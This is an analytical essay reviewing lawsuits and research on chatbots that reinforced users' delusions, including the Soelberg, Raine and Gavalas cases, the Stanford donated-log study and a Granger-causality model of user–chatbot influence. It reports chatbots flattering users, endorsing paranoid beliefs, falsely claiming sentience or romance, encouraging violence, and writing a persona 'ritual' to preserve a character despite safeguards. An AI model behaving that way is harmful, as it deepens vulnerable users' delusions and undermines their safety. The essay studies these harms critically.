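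Some excerpts contain evidence of who raised an idea. In the bank's account, Soelberg himself brought up poisoning when he wrote that his mother, Adams, and a friend had tried to poison him, and ChatGPT then described this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt. On another occasion, he was disturbed when a printer in Adams's home office blinked. ChatGPT told him that it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, and that his mother knew about it. Here it is harder to tell who first suspected her, because his worry about the blinking may already have included her. The bank itself writes that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of his delusional thinking, which implies that the delusional ideas began with him.

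An exchange quoted by Hagens Berman suggests the opposite. Soelberg tells ChatGPT that he "kept resisting the fact that [you] kept saying" he was a genius with supernatural powers of observation. If so, the flattery came from the model and he at first rejected it, much as Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. But the square brackets mean that an editor supplied "you", the word that attributes the claim to ChatGPT. The editor's reading is plausible because Soelberg was writing to ChatGPT, but he also mentions God's gift and being "told to look up", so he may have meant another speaker. Searching the earlier messages for "genius" would probably settle whether ChatGPT had made the claim.

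The wording of his requests also matters. Hagens Berman reports that he asked ChatGPT for a clinical evaluation, and that it put his "Delusion Risk Score" at "Near zero" and wrote that he was being watched, as he believed. This is an alarming answer to almost any prompt, but the law firm's summary does not include the wording of his request. He may have asked whether he was ill, which would have given ChatGPT a chance to express doubt, or asked for a report to show people who doubted him, which would have steered it towards the answer he got.

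### His mental health before the conversations

Both estates accept that Soelberg was unwell before he began these conversations. According to Hagens Berman, his life was normal until 2018, when his mental health began to decline. He divorced, moved in with his mother, seemed to drink unsafely and showed suicidal behaviour. The bank describes him as "already mentally unstable" when he encountered GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

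This history doesn't show when the paranoia began. A person can go through divorce, heavy drinking and suicidal behaviour without believing that anyone is spying on him. Hagens Berman writes that he turned to ChatGPT "during this dark time", but that phrase covers several years. ChatGPT did not exist until November 2022, and the firm dates his hundreds of hours with GPT-4o from early 2025. If he was already accusing neighbours or relatives in 2023, the delusions did not begin in the 2025 conversations. If he was depressed and drinking but not paranoid, the conversations are a more important part of the explanation. Heavy drinking could also have contributed to both the paranoia and the long hours online.

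The federal complaint alleges that ChatGPT at first confirmed "Mr. Soelberg's suspicions and paranoia" and "before long" was suggesting delusions independently. That order would make ChatGPT an aggravating factor in Sarma's scheme rather than the trigger. Accepting the earlier illness, rather than claiming that ChatGPT caused it, helps both estates because they argue that OpenAI should have designed a product that recognised a user with such an illness and responded differently.

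### The Raine case and the demand for context

OpenAI has argued in another case that the complete record matters. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes short fragments of his chats. In November OpenAI answered that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about risk factors going back several years before he first used it.

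The request for context is fair. If the referrals are in the log, a reader who sees only the parents' quotations will misjudge how the chatbot usually behaved. But a count of referrals also omits context, including what ChatGPT wrote just before and after each one and whether they became rarer as the danger grew. Ms. A's chatbot gave her two accurate warnings while also encouraging her to keep looking for her brother, and a hundred referrals could likewise have appeared alongside replies that undermined them.

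Raine's statements about his past are evidence that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, but they do not show that the conversations made no difference. Even a full reading of the logs cannot prove that ChatGPT did not cause his death, because they don't record what would have happened if it had replied differently.

OpenAI's positions in the two disputes could be consistent, since a confidentiality agreement might apply to one user and not to another. But a company that holds the whole log can introduce missing context when it helps the defence. Families who have only fragments cannot check whether the rest would help their case.

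### Google and the role-play argument

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after two months of intense conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026. *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports the father's allegations that Gavalas began with ordinary tasks such as help with writing and later scouted the site of a possible violent mission. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Gavalas had no documented history of mental health problems and that Gemini called him its husband.

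A Google spokesperson told the press that the conversations were part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. In its May 2026 motion to dismiss the case, Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability claims and that the father has no basis for a claim under California's unfair competition law. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), a short summary of the motion, mentions no argument about role play, but that doesn't mean Google has dropped the idea. At this stage an American court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a dispute over whether Gavalas was pretending would normally come later.

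A role-play defence would need to show more than that the text reads like fiction. It also matters who proposed the story and whether the user still thought it was a story at the end. People can begin a game and come to believe in it, and a trip to a real place to prepare for a mission would be strong evidence that Gavalas had. Asking the chatbot does not always help to distinguish a game from a belief. When Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, it told him that it was not.

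Google also maintains, in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, that Gemini had clarified it was an AI. According to The Decoder, the company added that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to crisis hotlines. The family alleges that Gemini made no such referral, but Enterprise AI World's account does not make clear whether they mean the whole two months or only the final conversation. If they mean only the final conversation, both sides could be right.

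### How each party's interest shapes its excerpts

| Who selects | What they want to show | What they put forward | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soelberg, in his videos | His suspicions were correct | Chats in which ChatGPT agreed with him | How often it disagreed |
| Adams's estate | ChatGPT turned him against his mother | The printer and the supposed poisoning | What he had already written about her |
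| Soelberg's estate | ChatGPT deepened his illness | The "genius" exchange and the risk score | What he asked for |
| Raine's parents | ChatGPT coached their son | Short fragments of the chats | How often it urged him to get help |
| OpenAI, in the Raine case | Other causes explain the death | The number of referrals and his earlier risk factors | What surrounded each referral |
| Google, in the Gavalas case | Gemini behaved responsibly within a fiction | Reminders that it was an AI, and referrals to hotlines | Whether he still saw it as fiction |

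Excerpts from any of these parties can be authentic and still mislead, because each party can probably find messages that support its position in hundreds of hours of conversation.

A complete record would settle many of the factual disputes. It would show whether Soelberg or ChatGPT first described his mother as an enemy. If ChatGPT did, the earlier messages would show whether he had been hinting at this for weeks. The record would also show whether they ever discussed killing her and, if so, whether ChatGPT encouraged him or tried to stop him.

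The lawyers would still quote selectively, since no jury will read hundreds of hours of chat, but each side could check the other's quotations against the same text. They could also agree on a sampling rule before looking, such as every twentieth conversation, and have people who work for neither side label the replies. That would give a fair estimate of how often ChatGPT validated Soelberg. A rare conversation about violence could easily fall outside the sample, so finding one would need a separate search.

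OpenAI's records may also have gaps. Any conversations that Soelberg deleted in the spring of 2025 were probably gone by the time the bank sued in December. To learn when he formed suspicions that he only later typed, the courts would need medical or police records, or the memories of people who knew him between 2018 and 2025. Adams, who lived with him, could have told them the most, but she is dead.

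Disclosure in a lawsuit does not necessarily make a log available to psychiatrists or the public. In the copyright case, a protective order forbids recipients of the logs from sharing them without permission, and a court could easily impose similar terms on Soelberg's private conversations. If the parties settle before trial, the videos may remain the fullest public record of what ChatGPT told him.

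## Nineteen people who donated their logs to Stanford researchers

Moore and colleagues, a team from Stanford and several other universities, analysed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations between chatbots and nineteen people whose chatbot use reportedly harmed them. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. The logs of two people made up 48 per cent of the messages. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, so someone else must have supplied that person's log.

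A set of logs can show whether a pattern from a single case, such as Brooks's, occurs in others. But these nineteen people are very unusual among chatbot users, and how the researchers found them affects what their logs can show.

### From a survey question to nineteen logs

The researchers recruited some participants through an open survey. Visitors to the home page of their project, SPIRALS, see the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" and can describe the experience, with or without transcripts. Anyone who answers yes already believes a chatbot harmed them. People who still believe their delusions, or who blame their illness on drugs or lost sleep, have little reason to respond. So even if the chatbot had raised the delusional ideas first in most of the nineteen logs, that would not show that chatbots usually do.

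Since sharing transcripts is optional, some people may tell their story but withhold the log. They may be most reluctant to share a log in which they pushed the chatbot hard. The donated logs do include sexual role play, though, so embarrassment does not stop everyone.

Many participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group. Etienne Brisson, a former business coach from Quebec, founded it after a relative's crisis. Brisson and Allan Brooks, who moderates the group, put the researchers in touch with participants. Michigan Public (2026) reported about 200 members in January 2026, including friends and relatives of the people affected. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* puts membership at about 400 and reports that the group vets newcomers because defenders of AI trolled its early versions. According to Futurism, the group supports people after a crisis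 and tries to get others out of one.

Members who discuss their experiences may come to explain them in the same way, much as a newspaper article may have influenced the Danish student. This can affect who donates and which conversations they choose, although it cannot change the words in an old log. Brisson told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Daily Sabah, that most of the group's 300 members had used ChatGPT. Among the donated messages with a known model, 81 per cent came from conversations with GPT-4o, so the logs are a poor guide to other companies' chatbots.

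The researchers also included people from widely read news stories, referred to them by journalists. Journalists look for striking cases and for people willing to talk about them, so these referrals probably made the sample more extreme. The sample also overlaps with the press reports, so a reader who adds the two together may count some people twice.

Finally, the researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to parse or had no signs of delusion. The results may therefore not apply to conversations in other languages. Excluding logs that were hard to parse favours people who knew how to export their history, but that skill probably has little to do with whether the user or the chatbot led the conversation.

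Excluding logs without delusions has a much larger effect. Suppose 1,000 people have equally flattering conversations with a chatbot and 19 of them become delusional. Researchers who read only those 19 people's logs will find flattery in every one, even if flattery had no effect. To learn whether flattery makes delusions more likely, they would also need logs from the other 981. The Stanford researchers do not claim that their method can tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

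The researchers also had almost no diagnoses or medical outcomes for the nineteen people. UCSF and Stanford are planning a study of patients with mental illness, which should help provide these (UCSF, 2026). Patients won't have to blame a chatbot for anything to take part, but the study will miss people who never sought treatment.

### Twenty-eight codes

The researchers defined 28 codes for what a chatbot or user does in a message. The chatbot might claim to be conscious, for example, or dismiss evidence against the user's theory. The user might express loneliness or treat the chatbot as a person. The codes fall into five groups: sycophancy, delusion, relationships, mental health and harm.

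A language model labelled the messages. For each code, it received a message, the three messages before it and a description of what the code included and excluded. It then scored how strongly the message fitted the code, from 0 to 10. A score of at least 7 or 9, depending on the code, counted as a yes.

Three earlier messages are often too few to show that a user steered the chatbot. If the user asks it at the start of a conversation to play a goddess, the model that labels the two-hundredth message isn't given that request. The yes-or-no labels also hide escalation, because a user's first tentative claim to special powers and a later, completely confident one can each count as one delusional message.

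To check the labels, members of the team judged 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. For each code, they took ten messages that the model had flagged and ten at random, and three people judged each message. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Overall, kappa was 0.613 among the human judges and 0.566 between the model and the human majority, but it varied greatly from code to code.

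| Code | Model and human majority | Among humans |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| User endorses a delusion | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 0.24 | 0.17 |

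Each row depends on only 20 messages, so these values are rough. The model was good at recognising a chatbot's declarations of love and claims of sentience. It was much less reliable on the two codes for delusion endorsement, which matter most for working out whether the user or the chatbot led.

The model also tended to flag too many messages. Of the 280 chosen at random, it flagged 49, while the human majority flagged 25. If the whole collection had the same error rate, the model's counts would be about twice those of human readers, although the counts for some codes would be much closer than for others.

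### How often the codes appeared

Moore and colleagues report that chatbots displayed sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of their messages, and that more than 45 per cent of all messages showed signs of delusion. Both categories are broader than they sound. Restating the user's point to show understanding, as a sympathetic listener would, is enough for a reply to count as sycophantic, and 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages did this. The delusion category includes talk of awakening and other metaphysical themes, as well as messages in which the user treats the chatbot as a person, which all nineteen people did.

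The narrower codes for endorsing a delusion applied to about 15.5 per cent of user messages and 29 per cent of chatbot messages, averaged across participants. Chatbots usually write longer messages, as ChatGPT did with Brooks, and one delusional sentence can be enough for a message to count, so the higher chatbot figure does not necessarily mean that the chatbots led.

The researchers confirmed by hand 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases. After the 82 messages about violence against others, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3 per cent.

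Only three participants wrote more than four messages with suicidal thoughts, and only two wrote more than four with violent thoughts. The labels on the chatbots' replies are less certain than those on the users' messages, because a model assigned them. When human judges checked ten replies that the model had flagged as facilitating violence, they rejected the label on seven, so the true rate of such replies could be well below one in three.

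At least one of the violent exchanges is hard to attribute to a labelling error. A user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him. In the published exchange, the user threatened to kill before the chatbot made this suggestion, which gave him a new reason to think his girlfriend could return.

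### Romance within three messages

Fifteen of the nineteen participants expressed romantic interest in a chatbot. According to Moore and colleagues, when a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in the next three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

These figures must be ratios of odds rather than of probabilities. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 45,086 messages, or 11.5 per cent of all messages from either side. The researchers estimate the usual chance of finding at least one such message among any three as 1 − (1 − 0.115)³, or about 31 per cent. A probability 7.4 times as high would be more than 200 per cent, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 gives a probability of about 77 per cent, which is still a large increase, to about two and a half times the usual chance.

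The result doesn't show that users led and chatbots followed. The researchers started counting from the user's message, so the chatbot's message had to come second. Once a romance is under way, nearly every declaration follows one from the other side. Suppose a chatbot declares its love on Monday, the user returns the sentiment on Tuesday, and the chatbot then repeats its declaration. The researchers' method counts the repetition as a response to the user, although the chatbot started the exchange.

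The comparison also mixes romantic conversations with all the others. Suppose one of ten equally long conversations is a romance, and the chatbot expresses love in half its replies there, whatever the user has just written. It never does so in the other nine, so it expresses love in 5 per cent of all its replies. After a romantic message from the user, it does so 50 per cent of the time, because such messages occur only in the romance. That is ten times the overall rate, even though the user's message had no effect on the reply.

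In the pooled logs, romantic messages from chatbots made up 11.5 per cent of all messages. That is more than 20 per cent of chatbot messages if the chatbots wrote about half of the total. In the average participant's log, only about 9 per cent of chatbot messages were romantic. Romance was therefore concentrated among some of the heaviest users, who probably raised the pooled figure.

A better approach would be to find the first romantic message in each log and check whether the user or the chatbot wrote it, though even this can be misleading. One participant fell in love after a chatbot wrote love letters in the voice of a character from a screenplay. The chatbot may have written the first romantic message, but the participant had asked it to play the character.

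### Claims of sentience and longer conversations

Conversations also tended to continue longer after a chatbot misrepresented its sentience. After a romantic message from either the person or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. These patterns might mean that chatbots keep people talking by claiming to be conscious or in love.

The calculation does not establish this. For every message, the researchers counted how many messages remained in the conversation. They then compared messages with and without a given code, adjusting for each message's relative position in its conversation. Among messages at the same relative position, those with more messages still to come are the ones from longer conversations. At the halfway point, for example, 7 messages remain in a conversation of 14, and 700 remain in one of 1,400.

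The finding therefore mostly shows that claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. The claims may have prolonged those conversations, but a user already attached to a chatbot may also talk to it longer and ask more often whether it is alive. Length can also affect the chatbot. *DelusionEval* found that every 100 earlier messages raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points.

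Comparing conversations that had reached the same number of messages, say 50, would be more informative. It would show whether a claim of sentience at that point predicted how many more messages followed. The user's existing attachment could still explain the result, but the comparison would no longer depend on the conversation's final length.

### Who raised the idea

The researchers' short summaries of the nineteen logs are more useful than the counts for tracing where a belief began. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), the researchers think that a person usually presents an unusual or grandiose idea, and the model then affirms it and sometimes helps to build on it. In this account, the user raises the idea first, as Brooks did with his vague remarks about physics.

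Some of the summaries fit this pattern less well. One participant came to believe there was a way to see into the future after a chatbot explained some physics wrongly. Another asked for mind-blowing insights about reality but didn't propose a theory. The chatbot invented one called "Stillness Wave Theory", and the two then developed it together. At the other extreme, one participant asked the chatbot to disregard reality.

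Fiction makes the origin of a belief especially hard to find. One participant began by using a chatbot to write stories and ended up believing it was a sentient version of a fictional character. A summary, possibly of the same person, describes a user who wrote stories about cosmology and created a new form of mysticism. This user asked the chatbot to role-play as a prophet and help write mystical texts, and eventually identified the chatbot with one of the beings in those texts.

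The user clearly steered these conversations by asking for fiction, but did not ask to be deceived. The log shows when the role play began, but possibly not when the user started to believe the story. The researchers revised their instructions to the labelling model many times to help it distinguish role play from sincere statements, and they still recommend checking its labels by hand.

The researchers interviewed many of the participants, whose accounts corroborated the logs. This makes it less likely that the apparent delusions were only games. The interviews are weaker evidence of whether the user or the chatbot led, because the participants were looking back on conversations they already considered harmful, often with the help of a support group.

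A separate interview study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), has the same limitation. Its nine participants identified themselves as having had such an experience. They often began with practical tasks and later turned to the chatbot for emotional support, role play or intensive collaboration. Several came to see it as alive or sentient without intending to. Their accounts fit the view that a chatbot can trigger a delusion, but most people probably start with practical tasks, including those about to fall ill for another reason. Some also described sleep deprivation, which may have come before or after the strange ideas.

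### A personality pasted into new chats

Other participants reused messages in new conversations to steer the chatbot. One, who repeatedly engaged in sexual role play, asked a chatbot for a ritualistic message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot's message included the line "She is mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The participant pasted it into several new conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and told the participant, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding."

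A reader with only one of the later conversations would see the user paste in an elaborate description of a goddess-like being and the chatbot respond in character. The user would seem to have written the character and imposed it on the chatbot. The earlier conversation shows that the chatbot wrote the first version at the user's request. With all the conversations, the reader could compare the versions and work out who added each detail.

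Persona messages also complicate the counts. When a user pastes in text that a chatbot wrote, it appears in the log as a user message, so any delusional claims in it may count towards the user's total. If the user adds claims while revising the message and the chatbot repeats them, those claims may count towards the chatbot's total.

Other participants also tried to preserve a chatbot's identity. Six of the nineteen logs contained rituals of some kind. One user invented a greeting, "the wave is fleeting", to check that the same chatbot was answering. The first appearance of such a phrase could show when the user began to think of the chatbot as a particular being, though the phrase may look meaningless in a single conversation. Five participants donated only one conversation, so there is no way to check whether a phrase or persona in it came from an earlier one.

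Missing context may also help to explain a result from *DelusionEval*, the test that Moore and colleagues built from excerpts of these logs. GPT-4o's new replies showed delusional behaviour about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for the original replies, most of which had also come from GPT-4o. For sycophancy, the figures were 35.5 and 62.2 per cent. Moore and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, they had deliberately selected harmful conversations. If GPT-4o gives a delusional answer to a message half the time, and researchers keep only those answers, every original reply will be delusional but only about half of the new ones will be. Second, GPT-4o had less context in the test. It saw at most 20 messages at a time, without the original system instructions or any memory of other conversations. It may also have been a different version of the model. Kirgis and colleagues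 found that the behaviour of a model they reached through the same programming interface reversed completely within two months. The original excerpts make GPT-4o look worse than it usually was with these users if selection explains the gap, while the test makes it look safer than it was in use if missing context does. Repeating the test on randomly chosen excerpts would remove the effect of the researchers' selection, so any remaining gap would have another cause, such as the missing context or the users' habit of regenerating answers.

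## A statistical test of who influences whom in the donated logs

The counts from the nineteen donated logs show how often users and chatbots endorsed delusions, but not whether one side's messages made the other's more likely. To test this, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from those logs in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. They conclude that users and chatbots reinforced each other. They estimate that users have a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots have a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. Over a whole conversation, the largest influence in their estimates is that of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones.

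They wanted to test this against the possibility, which Pierre and colleagues considered for Ms. A, that the delusion would have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied.

### Prediction and causation

An experiment would be the best test, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's replies to see whether people become deluded. They instead used Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger formalised in 1969. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the past of both series predicts the second better than its own past alone.

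A researcher can use a user's earlier messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion, because someone who has just written something delusional is likely to do so again. If adding the chatbot's earlier messages improves the prediction, the chatbot's messages Granger-cause the user's.

Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, warns that the name "Granger causality" can mislead, because the method detects only that one thing predicts another. In Elvira's example, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure. A researcher who measured only those two might find that one predicted the other, even if neither affected the other. Mehta and colleagues accept this limit, describing a link over time as necessary but not sufficient for causal influence.

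### Four pathways

The statistical model uses only one kind of label, a yes or no for whether a message endorses a delusion. It has four pathways of influence: from the chatbot to the user, from the user to the chatbot, and from each side's earlier messages to its own later ones. Each pathway has a running total of influence, *z*, which rises after a delusional message and then shrinks:

z(t) = e^(−λ) × (z(t−1) + u(t))

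Here *t* counts the messages sent by the side being influenced. The new input, *u*, is the number of delusional messages the other side has sent since the influenced side last wrote. For a side's influence on itself, *u* is 1 if its previous message was delusional and 0 otherwise. The decay rate, λ, determines how quickly the influence fades. The half-life, ln(2)/λ, is the number of turns it takes for the influence to fall by half.

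The model then multiplies *z* by a strength, β, and adds the result to the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A chance of 50 per cent means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while a chance of 4.8 per cent means odds of about 1 to 20 and log-odds of about −3. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For a user's message, the full formula is:

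log-odds = α + β·z (from the chatbot) + β·z (from the user's own messages)

The baseline, α, is the log-odds when no influence from earlier messages remains. The chatbot's messages have a formula of the same form. Each participant has separate baselines and strengths, but the decay rates are the same for everyone. The table shows the strengths for an average participant. Its last column shows the average of β·z over all the messages the pathway could affect.

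| Pathway | Strength (β) | Decay rate (λ) | Half-life in turns | Average influence in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

### The effect of one delusional message

The average user's baseline log-odds are −2.98, so without any earlier influence the chance that a message endorses a delusion is about 4.8 per cent. If the chatbot then endorses a delusion for the first time in the conversation, the running total becomes e^(−0.86) × (0 + 1), or 0.42. Multiplying this by the strength of 1.25 gives 0.53. This raises the log-odds to −2.45 and the chance that the user's next message endorses a delusion to about 7.9 per cent.

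For the average chatbot, the baseline log-odds of endorsing a delusion are −2.57, which is a probability of about 7.1 per cent. If the user endorses a delusion, the running total becomes e^(−1.51), or 0.22. Multiplying this by 5.68 gives 1.25, which is added to the log-odds. The chance that the chatbot's next reply endorses a delusion then triples to about 21 per cent.

The published strengths exaggerate the contrast. The user's strength of 5.68 is about four and a half times the chatbot's 1.25, but the rule applies the decay once before the first reply, which removes more than three-quarters of the user's influence. The remaining influence is 2.4 times the chatbot's effect on the user.

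The next table follows these two messages further, assuming that neither side writes anything else delusional.

| Messages by the receiving side | Added to the user's log-odds | User's chance | Added to the chatbot's log-odds | Chatbot's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 4.8% | 0 | 7.1% |
| First | 0.53 | 7.9% | 1.25 | 21% |
| Second | 0.22 | 6.0% | 0.28 | 9.2% |
| Third | 0.09 | 5.3% | 0.06 | 7.5% |
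| Fourth | 0.04 | 5.0% | 0.01 | 7.2% |

The chatbot's influence outlasts the user's because about 42 per cent of it carries over from one message to the next, compared with 22 per cent of the user's. By the third message, the chatbot's influence is larger, but it raises the user's chance of endorsing a delusion by only half a percentage point. These estimates describe one message's direct effect over the next few turns, not over days or weeks.

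The difference may also be due to message length. Chatbots often write much longer messages than their users, as ChatGPT did with Brooks. A user may respond to one part of a long reply immediately and to another part two messages later, while a chatbot usually responds to all of a short message at once. That would make the chatbot's influence appear to last longer even if its replies had no deeper effect on the user's beliefs.

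The chatbot's average influence on the user (0.38) was higher than the user's on the chatbot (0.24), though the difference is uncertain because the margins of error overlap widely. A single delusional message from a user had a larger total effect over all later turns (about 1.6) than one from a chatbot (about 0.9). The chatbots' average was still higher because they endorsed delusions more often, sending 59,822 delusional messages compared with the users' 27,677, and the effects of repeated messages add up.

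### The comparison with a one-way model

To test whether chatbots influenced users, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second, reduced model without the pathway from chatbot to user. They compared the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how probable the observed labels are under each model. The log-likelihood was −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for the reduced model. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference, is about 2,988.

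The full model has three more parameters: the average strength of the chatbot's influence, how much that strength varies between participants, and its decay rate. Extra parameters improve the fit a little even when they describe no real effect. In that case, with three extra parameters, the statistic would average about 3 and exceed 16 only about once in a thousand times. The observed value of 2,988 is too large to be explained by chance.

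The statistic grows with the number of messages, so a large value does not mean that the chatbot's messages improve the predictions much. The log-likelihood improves by about 1,494 over 180,921 user messages, or 0.008 per message, which means that the full model gives the correct label a probability about 0.8 per cent higher in relative terms. If the reduced model gave the correct label a probability of 80 per cent, the full model would give it slightly less than 81 per cent. The improvement is presumably larger in delusional stretches and close to zero in conversations about everyday topics such as recipes.

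The test also compares only two explanations, and neither includes a cause outside the conversation, such as lack of sleep. If such a cause influenced both the user's and the chatbot's messages, the full model could still fit better, because the chatbot's messages would carry information about that cause. More messages would then make the misleading result look more certain.

### The chatbot's influence on itself

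The chatbot's influence on its own later replies averaged 1.09, almost three times the average for any other pathway. In about a quarter of chatbot messages it exceeded 2, enough to multiply the odds of endorsing a delusion by more than seven. The user's influence on their own messages reached that level in 3 per cent of user messages.

Because this influence fades slowly, it can build up over a long conversation. With the published averages, a chatbot that has endorsed delusions in a long, unbroken run of replies has about an 81 per cent chance of doing so again, even if none of the user's messages endorses one. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel and recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a delusional reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one.

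This has a plausible mechanism, since a chatbot produces each reply from a text that includes its earlier replies. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues gave models the same user messages with more or less of the preceding conversation. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Because the researchers controlled how much of the conversation the models received, this is better evidence of causation than a pattern in the original logs.

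However, the extra messages came from both sides, so they do not isolate the chatbot's influence on itself. When Moore and colleagues adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, longer histories still led to more delusional replies, so the chatbot's copying of its own behaviour cannot be the whole explanation. A more direct test of the chatbot's influence on itself would replace its earlier replies with sober ones and leave the user's messages unchanged.

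The effect of a delusional history also differs greatly between models. Given the same conversations, GPT-5.4 mini showed delusional behaviour in 11 per cent of the scored cases and a version of Grok 4.20 in about 70 per cent. Mehta and colleagues' estimates come largely from GPT-4o, and a newer chatbot's earlier messages might influence its later ones much less.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, used the Stanford labels to predict whether each of 207,443 chatbot messages would contain undesirable content. The odds were higher when a larger share of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (an odds ratio of 4.7) and when the user's previous message was undesirable (2.7). These ratios do not show which mattered more, because the first predictor is a share and the second is a yes or no. The paper also proposes a broad physical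 theory of how chatbots turn harmful, but the statistical results do not depend on it.

Johnson and Huo's results also suggest that the chatbot's earlier messages may influence its later ones less than they appear to. Within conversations, the correlation between the labels of consecutive chatbot messages was only 0.09. When they shuffled the messages, the correlation averaged −0.07, so undesirable replies cluster, but not strongly. Some of the persistence that Mehta and colleagues found may arise because some conversations are delusional throughout and others not at all. However, Johnson and Huo defined undesirable content differently, so the results are not directly comparable.

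They also found no clear effect of conversation length, which seems to contradict *DelusionEval*. But they compared early and late messages in real conversations, where the subject and the user's behaviour may also have changed. *DelusionEval* kept the user's latest message the same and changed only how much of the conversation came before it.

The user's steering can also look like the chatbot's influence on itself. Suppose a user opens a conversation by asking the chatbot to speak as a prophet, and it then makes prophetic claims in 50 replies. The request does not endorse a delusion, so it adds nothing to the user's measured influence. Each reply after the first follows another delusional reply, so the statistical model counts the persistence as the chatbot's influence on itself. A custom instruction would have the same effect without appearing in the conversation. So would a general tendency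 to flatter, if it led the chatbot to agree with delusional ideas throughout the conversation. It is therefore too early to conclude, as Mehta and colleagues do, that a chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies matters more than its sycophancy.

### Limits that Mehta and colleagues acknowledge

Mehta and colleagues note that their participants had relatively severe delusional episodes and gave their logs to a study of chatbot harms, so the results may not apply to other users. They did not run an experiment, and they acknowledge that Granger causality can mislead if the statistical model omits a cause or has the wrong form. Because there were only nineteen participants, they also urge caution about how much the influence varies from person to person. They did not study what happens after a chatbot refuses to endorse a delusion or corrects the user.

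The analysis treats the labels as free of error, although they are often wrong. Of the user messages that the labelling program flagged as delusional, about a third were not delusional according to the majority of three human judges. The program also missed a fifth of the user messages that the majority considered delusional. It did slightly better on chatbot messages.

Mehta and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels describe what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. This weakens their suggestion that chatbots may turn a mild delusion into a serious one by increasing the person's preoccupation and conviction. More frequent delusional messages might well indicate preoccupation, but yes-or-no labels cannot show growing conviction.

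Everyone in the sample had shown signs of delusion, so the estimated rise from 4.8 to 7.9 per cent comes from people who were very likely unusually susceptible to such replies. The rise could be much smaller, or zero, in people who never became delusional.

### Sleeplessness and a persisting topic

Mehta and colleagues mention hidden causes only in general terms, but two likely ones could produce much of their result. Suppose Daniel has ten conversations with a chatbot. He has slept well before nine of them, and in those neither side endorses a delusion. Before the tenth, he has been awake for two nights. He opens by asking whether the news might contain hidden messages, which does not count as endorsing a delusion. After that, each message from either side has a 50 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion, regardless of what the other side has just written.

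A researcher who sees only the labels picks one of the ten conversations at random. If the chatbot's first reply is not delusional, this is probably one of the nine ordinary conversations, and the chance that Daniel's next message is delusional is about 3 per cent. If the reply is delusional, this must be the tenth conversation, and the chance is 50 per cent. The chatbot's reply Granger-causes Daniel's message, although it had no effect on him, because it helps the researcher identify which conversation this is.

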